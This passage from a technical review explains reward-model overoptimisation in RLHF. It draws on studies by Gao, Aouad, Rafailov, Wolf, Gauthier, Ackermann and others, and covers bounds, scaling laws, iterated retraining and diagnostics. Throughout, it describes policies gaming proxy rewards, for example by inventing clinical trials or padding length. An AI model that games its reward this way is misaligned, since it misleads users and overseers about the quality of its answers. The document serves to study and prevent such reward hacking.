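The bound also grows quickly, because the factor √(1 + χ²) is always at least exp(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, about that of best-of-270 sampling, the factor is at least 10. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the typical training error is 0.1, the bound is then at least 1, which is already the most that two scores can differ. If the policy writes answers that had no chance of appearing in the training data, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The training error is also hard to know, because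 Tang and colleagues define it against the true reward, which comparisons don't reveal.

The paper separates two sources of this factor. The prompts may differ from those labellers worked on, and the policy may answer a given prompt differently. The overall factor is at most the product of a factor for prompts and one for answers. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 40% of those in use. The factor for prompts is then √(0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9) = √2, or about 1.4. If the factor for answers is at most 6 on every prompt, the overall factor is at most about 8.5. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy when users start asking about other things, even if the policy hasn't changed.

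Scoring more of the policy's answers reduces the sampling error but not the reward error just described, because the same reward model scores all the answers. Tang and colleagues' full theorem bounds the difference between a measured training objective and the true one by the sum of these two errors and a third, which comes from clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. With no KL penalty and one answer per prompt, the sampling term at 95% confidence is 0.09 for 1,000 prompts and 0.009 for 100,000.

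The paper suggests using preference data to reduce the reward error, since it can lower the training error or bring the training data closer to what the policy writes, but gives no rule for how many labels to buy. Other researchers update the reward model during training, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), or give less weight to answers whose scores look unreliable, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

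A reward model can also become less useful without its errors growing. Early in training, two answers to the same prompt might differ in quality by 2 points. If the reward model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, it will almost always rank them correctly. Later, when the policy answers competently every time, the difference might be 0.2 points, and with errors of the same size, the reward model ranks them correctly only 68% of the time. Methods such as GRPO learn from these differences. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that a reward has to distinguish meaningfully between the current policy's answers to the same prompt, which accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't ensure.

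### Measuring the rise and fall

The bound allows the error to grow but doesn't establish whether it does. Gao and colleagues measured the consequences in 2022, using a gold reward model in place of human labellers. They drew pairs of answers from a GPT-3 policy trained on human examples to follow instructions. They scored both answers with the gold model and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the comparisons as a test set.

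The labels in this design come from a single judge whose standards never change, with no misclicks or disagreements. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the cause must therefore lie in what the proxy learned from the comparisons.

The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They set the initial policy's average gold score to 0, so later scores are gains, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. They plotted these gains against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two simple curves fitted the results, with constants α and β fitted separately for each method. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.

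| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain falls back to zero at | 2 times the peak's d | 2.7 times the peak's d |

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400. By best-of-60,000, the gain has fallen to 1.16. Halving β would double the gain at the peak and quadruple the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

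The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new results followed the curve. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

In one example from the experiment, a proxy with only 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer higher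 than the correct one. The gold score on a single question can go up and down, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

### What made the decline worse or better

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the peak came later and was higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so larger proxies differed from smaller ones mainly in β.

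More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Reusing the same data didn't substitute for more of it. Proxies trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons reached a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 reached 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 reached 0.655. The extra passes made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, while the larger data set raised it substantially.

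Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not run into the proxy's errors noticeably sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but it started from a higher score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small by current standards.

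The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a smaller KL divergence. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It could prevent a decline, but it gave no better answers than an unpenalised run stopped at the same divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, so those curves show training in which only the algorithm's limit on the size of each step held the policy near its starting point.

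KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. With reinforcement learning, the gold score both peaked and declined at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n sampling. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore stop another too early or let it over-optimise.

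Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to unfamiliar answers, meaning those unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the range where that holds. Ordinary noise would explain why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score, and unfamiliar answers would explain why it later falls. The argument is reasonable, because well-behaved noise can't produce a fall, but it works by elimination. The researchers didn't measure how much of the error came from unfamiliar answers, and rare, very large errors on familiar ones could also make the gold score fall.

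The experiment could also understate the problem in practice, because the proxies and the gold model share the GPT-3 architecture and may make some of the same mistakes.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they propose that the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

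```
√( min( log M, K ) )
```

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help when the KL budget is small, nor does raising the KL budget when there are few comparisons.

In this model, training means picking a good answer from a large pool. Each answer has a true score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each answer is suitable with probability p. The policy has access to the comparisons but not the scores.

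A KL budget limits how much a policy can improve because good answers are rare. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above average, and picking it uses roughly log N nats of the budget. Aouad and colleagues prove that no other way of using K nats gains more than σ√(2K).

The limit from the data depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. If a policy picks an answer outside this set, its expected score is only average. On a given prompt, about 2pM of the covered answers are suitable, so even with their exact scores, a policy's expected gain would be no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The paper's exact bound uses 1 + 2pM in place of 2pM.

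A policy can nearly reach these limits. Suppose labellers take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked suitable answer then comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when both budgets are large. The same rate holds if labellers choose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, but with worse constants.

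The law implies that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). With an invented p of one in a thousand, the bound gives

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |

Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidates. The gain rises much more slowly. If a developer keeps the same data and trains for longer, the comparisons soon provide no further guidance.

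In the model, the policy only stops improving past that point. The ideal proxy gives every answer outside the data an average score, so training does not push the policy towards any of them. A neural network instead extrapolates from the answers it was trained on, and may give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. The law therefore describes how much a policy can gain, while the decline that Gao and colleagues measured depends on how a particular reward model extrapolates.

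To test the law, the researchers had their 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

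This is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. Noise also worsened the fits. When the gold model's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels, the law explained roughly 95% to 96% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract.

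A more important limit for staleness is that the researchers never trained a policy. They selected or reweighted answers that the reference policy had already written, and the proxies had learned from that same policy's answers to other prompts. Reinforcement learning can make the policy write things that 8,192 samples would never contain. The researchers also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. And since p is unknown for real data, a developer can use the law to adjust the KL budget as the data set grows, but not to choose the starting budget.

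### The same decline without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit and trains only on the recorded pairs, without drawing new answers from the policy. Yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same rise and fall. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries with those in the data set.

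As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates first rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policies declined soonest, while the largest IPO policy showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

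Test accuracy did not predict where summary quality peaked. For DPO and SLiC, the quality of a policy's summaries had little or no correlation with how accurately its implicit reward ranked the two answers in a pair.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. The DPO loss depends on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities changes from the reference policy, not on their total probability. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and β = 1. The loss is smallest when A is 1.5 times as likely as B. A policy that gives 60% to A and 40% to B achieves this, but so does one that gives 0.6% to A, 0.4% to B and 99% to a third answer that nobody has judged.

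The second policy can also arise in training. In a small artificial task, the researchers trained a simple network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

In DPO, the implicit reward changes with every update to the policy, so this decline isn't strictly staleness. But both problems arise because the policy ends up writing answers that the comparisons contain little or no information about. The experiments used small models that are now old, and GPT-4 stood in for human judges, so they show that the decline can occur in DPO but not how large it would be for a current model.

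### A reward that stayed accurate for 100 steps

A fixed reward doesn't always deteriorate noticeably. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, using a reward from a model of about 26 billion parameters built by their company, FuturixAI. The larger model takes a solution and outputs the probability that the solution's final answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", adjusted it with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then left the reward unchanged.

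The true answers to the problems were known, but the reward was computed without them, so the researchers could compare the reward with actual correctness on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's accuracy, whereas a stale reward would have drifted upwards relative to accuracy. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the true answers reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

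An average gap can be flat because overrated and underrated answers cancel out, so the researchers also grouped answers by reward and compared each group's average reward with its accuracy. The typical difference was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary language-model judge built on the same model. The reward was therefore reasonably accurate across its range as well as on average.

But the conditions were favourable. A final answer in maths is either right or wrong, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, so it could often check whether a solution was correct. A judge of tone or helpfulness has nothing comparable to check. The run was also short. In the rubric experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reference reward peaked only at step 250, so a run that ended at step 100 would have looked like a success. This comparison is rough because steps in different experiments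 aren't equivalent. The result comes from one run of one small policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor say that larger policies and other subjects remain to be tested.

The larger model's probabilities became less accurate in another of the paper's runs, in which the policy trained for 50 steps only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error, but the larger model's probability that an answer was correct can still be compared with the truth. It averaged 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. The same model, with the same two fitted numbers, had slightly underrated answers on the full set of problems. The model accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to deceive it. The change of problems is the likelier cause, because the researchers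 had fitted the two numbers to answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and 83% of the answers in this run were wrong.

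## Does retraining the reward model keep it reliable?

If a reward model goes stale because the policy has started writing unfamiliar answers, developers can have labellers judge those answers and train the reward model again. In iterated RLHF they repeat this as a loop:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the trained policy and have labellers compare them. These judgments are *on-policy labels*.
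3. Refit the reward model, with or without the comparisons from earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy again, starting from where it stopped or from the reference policy.

Retraining on comparisons between the current policy's answers turns its common errors into training data. In the earlier example, answers citing an invented clinical trial made up 1% of the original data and 60% of the trained policy's answers. A comparison can teach the reward model to score this error lower only if exactly one of the two answers cites an invented trial. That is true of about 20 in 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) and about 480 in 1,000 from the trained policy. But if 99% of the policy's answers cite an invented trial, the number falls back to about 20. Retraining therefore works best before nearly all the policy's answers contain the error, unless labellers also compare them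 with older answers.

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that feedback must continue during training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first using iterated RLHF, in 2022. The Anthropic team found that its reward models were poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, and attributed this to having few such answers in the data. It restarted the policy from the same supervised model in every round. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) list Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Google's Gemini among the later systems whose developers periodically retrained the reward model on the policy's own answers.

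### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues measured the loop's effects using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for research on RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. With β = 0.0001, the KL penalty took only 0.02 points of reward from a policy 200 nats from its starting point, so it did little to prevent overoptimisation. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

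They compared three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, all rounds', or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds' worked best |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all models so far, or one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
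| Where the policy restarts | The reference policy, the last policy, or a point between | The reference policy was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences with all three ways of choosing comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the reference policy. Training on all the comparisons gave the best gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the researchers tried.

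Retraining on only the latest comparisons gives the clearest evidence that on-policy labels help. That reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons in every round, so more data can't explain its improvement. The advantage of keeping all the comparisons is harder to interpret, because by the fourth round that reward model had learned from 4,000. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help even when they all come from the initial policy. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of on-policy labels.

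When the reward models had 70 million parameters, combining old ones was a poor substitute for keeping old data. With 160 million parameters, optimising the mean or the minimum of the models' scores came close to the best method by the fourth round. Both options require running every past reward model on every answer.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after standardising both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round. Each new reward model therefore also goes stale, but later than the one before.

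### Why some restarts fail

Starting each round from the previous round's policy saves computation but worked badly. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the reference policy, with reward models trained on the same kind of sampled data, improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's answers becoming less varied after long optimisation. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely if the policy sometimes produces it. If 99.9% of a policy's answers invent a trial, the chance that a sample of eight includes one that doesn't is less than 1%, so even a perfectly corrected reward model rarely has a better answer to reward.

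The compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the beginning and end of the previous round. This improved the average score from round to round, but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most strongly. It worked better with larger reward models, and the researchers suggest that it might match restarting from the reference policy after more rounds. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards what the policy has learned and limits how much training can improve it.

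Repeatedly retraining the reward model isn't guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if refitting it on the answers it encourages gives the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated refitting converges to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only a little. Strong optimisation violates this condition. In the earlier example of a presentation cue, a bonus of 0.2 points raised the cue's share of answers from 2% to 53%, and a penalty of the same size would lower it from 2% to 0.04%. A modest correction to the reward model can therefore lead the policy to give very different answers, which the new labels didn't cover.

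### How the policy shapes the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining on the policy's answers can make the reward model's errors worse. Changing the policy changes those answers, and therefore the future reward, but ordinary training does not account for this effect.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J is the objective that the policy maximises (average reward minus the KL penalty), and L is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. Write φ*(θ) for the parameters that minimise this loss. If the reward model always adapts fully, the gradient of the policy's objective has two terms:

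```
total gradient  =   ∇θ J     +    (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇φ J
                  ordinary           steering

dφ*/dθ  =  − (∇²φφ L)⁻¹ ∇²φθ L
```

Standard algorithms follow the ordinary term, which gives the effect of changing the policy while the reward model stays fixed. The steering term multiplies the effect of a policy change on the refitted reward model by the effect of that model's change on the policy's objective. The second line gives the first effect, using second derivatives of the reward model's loss.

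Gauthier and colleagues show that following both terms is equivalent to ordinary training on a modified reward:

```
effective reward  =  r(x,y)  +  g · I(x,y)
```

Here I(x,y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters when answer y gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of shift that most raises the policy's average reward. The extra term is positive if training the reward model on this answer would increase the policy's later rewards.

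Training that leaves this term out leads to what they call *alignment collapse*. The policy moves to answers that the reward model overrates. Labellers expose the error, but by the time the reward model has learned from them, the policy has moved to other overrated answers. The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward.

The exact term is not automatically a safeguard, since it favours answers that raise future rewards whether or not the rise is deserved. The approximation is safer. It considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. With the true reward U as the training target, this gives

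```
correction  =  − γ × (r − U) × ‖∇φ r‖²
```

where γ sets the strength and the last factor measures how easily training moves the score. An overrated answer always loses points, and an underrated one gains them. Suppose the long wrong answer about colds scores 2.5 but deserves 0.5, the short correct one scores and deserves 1.5, and γ‖∇φ r‖² is 0.6 for both. The long answer drops to 2.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.3, and the correct answer now leads.

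This version requires the true reward, which developers don't have. A second version replaces the true reward with the change in an answer's score between two successive reward models. If refitting has just lowered the score from 2.9 to 2.5, the method treats the answer as still overrated and lowers the score further.

### Tests of the correction

In a small simulation, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward was a sharp peak. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples. With the standard loop, the policy first approached the peak, then drifted away. With the correction based on the true reward, the policy reached the peak.

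The researchers also tested other changes to the simulation without adding the correction. Widening both layers to 256 units nearly eliminated the collapse. Training on the latest 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably help, but keeping all the samples let the standard loop approach the peak. More capacity or a complete history can provide much of the correction's benefit.

In a language test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, for 500 iterations with one prompt each. The policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens and learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the same language model served as the *oracle*, whose preferences counted as true. After each iteration, the oracle compared the chosen answer with one of its own, and the last layer of the reward model was trained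 on that comparison. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the oracle, against the standard loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using score changes, against the standard loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
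| Correction using the oracle, against correction using score changes | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first correction uses the oracle's judgement of every candidate, while the standard loop uses only the reward model's scores, so the 63.2% is not a fair measure of foresight. Anyone who could query the oracle this way in practice could train on its preferences directly. The second correction did not use the oracle to choose answers, and it won by a much smaller margin. Its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test and 0.057 on a two-sided test, and each policy comes from a single training run.

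The oracle's preferences are also an odd stand-in for human ones. They depend on the probability the frozen model assigns to an answer, so the oracle favours text the original model was likely to write. The correction that used it may have won partly by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. The table compares only trained policies, so it doesn't show whether any of them answered better than the original model.

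### Reconciling the two results

Retraining made the policy better on AlpacaFarm but failed in Gauthier and colleagues' small simulation. The set-ups differ in several ways.

| | AlpacaFarm, best configuration | Simulation that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A fixed gold model | The true reward itself |
| Old data | Kept from every round | Only the latest 50 samples |
| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Not exactly: it has about 1% of the gold model's parameters | Poorly: the network is too small for the sharp peak |
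| Where the policy restarts | The reference policy | Nowhere: it continues |

The difference is probably explained by how much old data was kept and the size of the reward model. Each study found that keeping all the data helped and that a larger reward model did better. Labelling errors can't explain the difference, because the judge was right by definition in both experiments.

An invented example shows how these two factors could interact. Suppose the best answers have 100 words, and a reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the policy writes 50-word answers, labellers prefer the longer ones, and strong optimisation may push the policy to 300 words. Labellers then prefer shorter answers, and retraining the reward model may lead the policy to write only 10 words. Each reward model is accurate for the answers it was trained on, but the policy keeps missing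 100 words. A more flexible reward model trained on labels from both rounds could learn that quality peaks somewhere between 50 and 300 words.

Restarting the policy may matter as much. In AlpacaFarm, the policies that failed to recover were those that continued from the last round, as Gauthier and colleagues' policies always do. Reconciling the two studies this way is an inference. Neither study varied all these factors together in a language model, and neither used human labels.

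### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels cost money and time, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model using the comparisons they already have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. For a comparison between answers A and B, the importance weight is

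```
weight = current(A|x) × current(B|x) / ( reference(A|x) × reference(B|x) )
```

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a plain one and one that cites a trial. The reference policy cites the trial 10% of the time and the current policy 80%. The factor is then 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the citing answer and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for the plain one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each row below represents a group of similar comparisons, including small variations on the same answer.

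| Pair | Share of old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and plain | 81% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Plain and citing | 18% | 1.8 | 32% |
| Citing and citing | 1% | 64 | 64% |

The last column matches what the current policy would produce, so the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the reward model's loss on current answers. Weighting matters most if the reward model is too simple to be accurate on all answers, because the weights then improve its fit to the policy's current answers and worsen its fit to answers the policy no longer produces.

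Weighting the old comparisons increases variance. Among 1,000 of them, about ten carry 64% of the weight, so a few careless labels among those ten can distort the reward model. By a standard formula, the weighted data is equivalent to only about 24 equally weighted comparisons.

If the reference policy would cite a trial in only one of a million answers, 1,000 comparisons will almost certainly include no such answer, so there is nothing to reweight. This is true even though the method's formal condition holds, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability. Reweighting can correct the reward model's priorities among the kinds of answers already in the data, but it can't supply judgments of new ones.

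In the researchers' main test, a 1-billion-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts and a gold reward model judged the summaries. The policy's average win rate over three seeds against the data set's own summaries was 62.9% with ordinary training, 71.4% after one refit of the reward model and 73.6% after two. In a longer run with one seed, the win rate levelled off at about 75% after four refits.

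The weights may account for little of this gain. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison could have a weight above 1.0023. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely kept a weight of about 0.9. The reward model therefore trained on almost equally weighted data. Flattening the ratios less gave no consistent improvement.

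The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each refit. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain from one refit therefore came from letting the policy move further from where it started. The rest might come from the weights or from training a new reward model with somewhat different errors. A refit without weights would help separate these two explanations.

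The evidence for reweighting itself is better in a two-dimensional example where the researchers did not flatten the weights. A reward model with four hidden units became inaccurate as the policy changed. Reweighting restored its accuracy near the current policy and let training continue almost to the optimum.

### Giving the reward model access to the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, instead change the reward model's input. Their method, R2M, adds the policy's hidden states (its last-layer activations) to the text. They had found that answers with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than answers with different labels.

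An attention layer extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own reading of the answer. The combination relies on the text at first, and the hidden states gain influence as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and uses these pairs to update the attention layer and the final scoring layer. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the extra computation small.

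This loop adds no new judgment of quality, because the reward model's own scores determine which answer it is trained to prefer. If it scores an answer with an invented trial at 2.5 and a correct answer at 1.5, the update favours the first answer and widens the gap between the scores. The hidden states might change the ranking, but nothing outside the two models can correct it.

R2M nevertheless did well on tests with outside judges. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.4% after ordinary training and 34.5% with R2M. Updating only the scoring layer on the reward model's own choices gave 31.0%, so the hidden states seem to help beyond self-training. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate fell to 25.4%. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3%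 to 81.6%.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This shows that it became better at judging ordinary answers, but the test doesn't measure its accuracy on the policy's latest ones. Huang and colleagues also report that R2M's policies earned higher rewards at larger KL divergences, which is weak evidence against overoptimisation because the reward model was also changing. The AlpacaEval results are more persuasive, but they cover only the final policy, so they don't show whether its gold score had begun to fall.

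### When new labels are worse labels

On-policy labels compare answers from the current policy, which are the ones the reward model has to score, but they may be less reliable than the original labels. Training tends to make a policy's answers more alike, and similar answers are harder to rank. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two answers' scores differ by 2 points, 88% of labellers choose the better answer and two labellers agree 79% of the time. When the scores differ by 0.2, only 55% choose the better answer and two labellers agree barely more than 50% of the time. Establishing which answer most labellers prefer then takes about 400 labels rather than a handful.

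Presentation also matters more in close comparisons. If labellers give the longer answer an extra 0.4 points, and the shorter answer is better by 2 points, they still choose the shorter one 83% of the time. If it is better by only 0.2 points, they choose it 45% of the time, so the longer answer usually wins. A reward model refitted on many such pairs may learn to predict the labels mainly from length, and the next round of training will then lengthen the answers.

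Two studies support parts of this account. Huang and colleagues observed that late in training, when answers became more homogeneous, the reward model often gave all the answers to a prompt nearly the same score. Wolf and colleagues found that answers became less varied when the same policy was carried from one round to the next. But these findings concern policies and model scores, not people's labels. The small repeat-judgment study described earlier offers only weak evidence that slight preferences are less stable, and its answers did not come from successive rounds of training.

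The retraining experiments can't test this idea, because their labels came from fixed models, which don't tire or lose interest when two answers look alike. Researchers could test it directly by mixing pairs from early and late rounds, having the same people judge each pair twice, and matching the answers' lengths in half of the pairs. If people repeated their first judgment less often on late-round pairs, and the drop was smaller where lengths differed, that would suggest they were using length to decide close comparisons.

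Developers can widen the gap between compared answers by pairing each new answer with an older one, as Gauthier and colleagues did with answers from their frozen model. These labels should be easier to repeat, and they show whether the policy has improved. But they give less information about which of two current answers is better, and algorithms such as GRPO learn from differences between current answers.

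## How can one tell which failure is at work?

The usual sign of trouble is that the reward keeps rising while people like the answers less. You can't see this from the reward curve alone. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two different reward models. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

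Outside ratings show that something has gone wrong but don't identify the cause. Suppose the reward for a policy's health answers rises throughout training, while the share of users who prefer them to the original model's answers falls from 60% to 45%. The labellers may have wanted detail where users want brevity, so the reward model correctly predicts the labellers' preferences but not the users'. The reward model may be giving points for headings that neither group cares about. Or the policy may have started citing invented trials, which were absent from the reward model's training data. Each would produce the same two curves, but new labels from the same labellers would help with the invented trials and not with the users' preference for brevity.

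### Repeating labels to measure disagreement

To measure disagreement, developers can have people judge the same pairs again, giving some pairs to the same person after a delay and others to someone new. The reward model isn't used in this test, so its errors can't lower the agreement rate. The rate also gives the reward model's accuracy ceiling on those pairs.

If labellers repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with one another only 68% of the time, most of the disagreement is between people with stable views. If both figures are 68%, labellers disagree with one another no more often than with their own earlier choices, which suggests that they were careless or that the options were nearly equal.

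Labellers may all enjoy flattery, so high agreement doesn't show that their labels are right. When agreement is low, the reason may only be that training has made the policy's answers more alike. Developers can check this by having the same people compare new answers with older ones that are clearly different. If agreement recovers, the similarity probably caused the disagreement.

### Editing answers to detect a cue

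To test the effect of a cue such as headings, a developer can run the counterfactual test described earlier on the policy's own answers, with and without the cue. People should judge the same pairs to show whether they share the reward model's preference. If they do, the developer has to decide whether the policy should follow that preference.

The result is harder to interpret if a cue becomes common only after the policy has changed. For example, a reward model can have always given headings undeserved points, but if few of the original answers had headings, the damage appears only once the policy uses them more often.

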